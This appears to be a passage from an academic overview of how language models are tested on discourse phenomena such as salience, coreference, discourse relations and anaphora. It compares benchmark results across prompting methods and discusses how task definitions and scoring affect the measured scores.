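Questions can cover relations that are hard to turn into a pair of texts, such as which person in a long article is most important. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) contains 11 such tasks, some in up to 12 languages. Two people each solved 30 examples of every English task, and on each one they scored higher than all the models, including GPT-5, but not perfectly.

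GPT-5's scores show how much the instructions matter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two people or things is more prominent in the text? | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| Do two marked phrases refer to the same thing? | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Which of 17 relations holds between two passages? | 48.0 | 38.4 |
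| How many times does the text mention a given person or thing? | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The researchers defined prominence by how many of five summaries mention the person or thing, but the prompt only asks which one is "more salient". A model that uses "salient" differently loses points, and examples may help by conveying the definition. Counting mentions also depends on conventions. "Kim said she liked to take photos of herself with her cat" mentions Kim four times if "her" counts, and a model that leaves out "her" gets no credit.

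Labels cause similar problems. In 222 cases, GPT-5 called a relation an explanation where the annotators had called it causal. "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" gives a cause, while "This hat will fit because I've had the same one before" gives a reason for believing that the hat will fit. A model may understand both sentences but classify them differently from the annotators. With minimal pairs, the researcher doesn't have to explain such a distinction to the model.

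Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, provide a rare comparison on the same data. The word "otherwise" can link two clauses in several ways, and in "Take an umbrella, otherwise you'll get wet" it means "because if not". The creators of the dataset had put phrases like this between the clauses and measured which one a model found least surprising. Mistral-7B chose correctly in 59% of cases and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, in 56%. Li and Carenini instead asked newer models to pick the right category from a list:

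| Information in the prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the categories | 35.5% | 34.3% |
| Names and definitions | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Names, definitions and examples | 71.8% | 66.1% |

When given only the category names, the newer models did worse than much smaller ones scored by surprisal, but they did better when given definitions and examples. The first row therefore reflects how well the models understood the category names at least as much as how well they understood "otherwise". The phrase "because if not" is ordinary English, so it needs no definition.

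In another BeDiscovER task, models had to name the relation between two passages. GPT-5-mini got between 36% and 57% right, depending on which theory of discourse the annotators had followed. The best system trained on labelled examples, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, got between 65% and 83%. That system had learned the annotators' habits from the training data, so the gap doesn't only reflect a difference in understanding.

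Both benchmarks also include tasks that need no technical labels. When DeepSeek-R1 had to put shuffled short stories back in order, it got the complete order right in 77.1% of cases. This tests coherence more rigorously than deciding which of two versions is less surprising, and it doesn't depend on an artificial ending. But the stories have been public since 2016, and Li and Carenini can't tell how much the models memorized in training.

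The 2026 study of anaphors, the expressions that refer back to something earlier in a text, used both methods on the same texts. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* measured surprisal at the anaphor and then asked a question about its antecedent. The table lists the models that showed the full pattern expected from people:

| What varied | By surprisal | By answers |
|---|---|---|
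| Title and number of sentences in between | GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| Distance in time and space within the story | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| How typical the antecedent and its rival were | none | Llama-3.1-8B |

Only GPT-2-XL in the first experiment showed the pattern on both measures. Some of the disagreement comes from how accuracy was scored. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B answered nearly every question in the first experiment correctly, so their accuracy could hardly differ between versions, while surprisal can still vary when every answer is right. Each experiment had only 16 or 19 texts, so one changed answer moves a version's accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. Another language model judged the answers, and any mistakes it made would add noise.

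The wording of a question can also help a model find the answer. After the story about the mechanic and the metal chair, the question is what piece of metal furniture the mechanic kicked out of frustration. A model can answer by looking for the sentence with "mechanic", "kicked" and "metal" in it, even if it didn't connect the furniture with the chair while processing the story.
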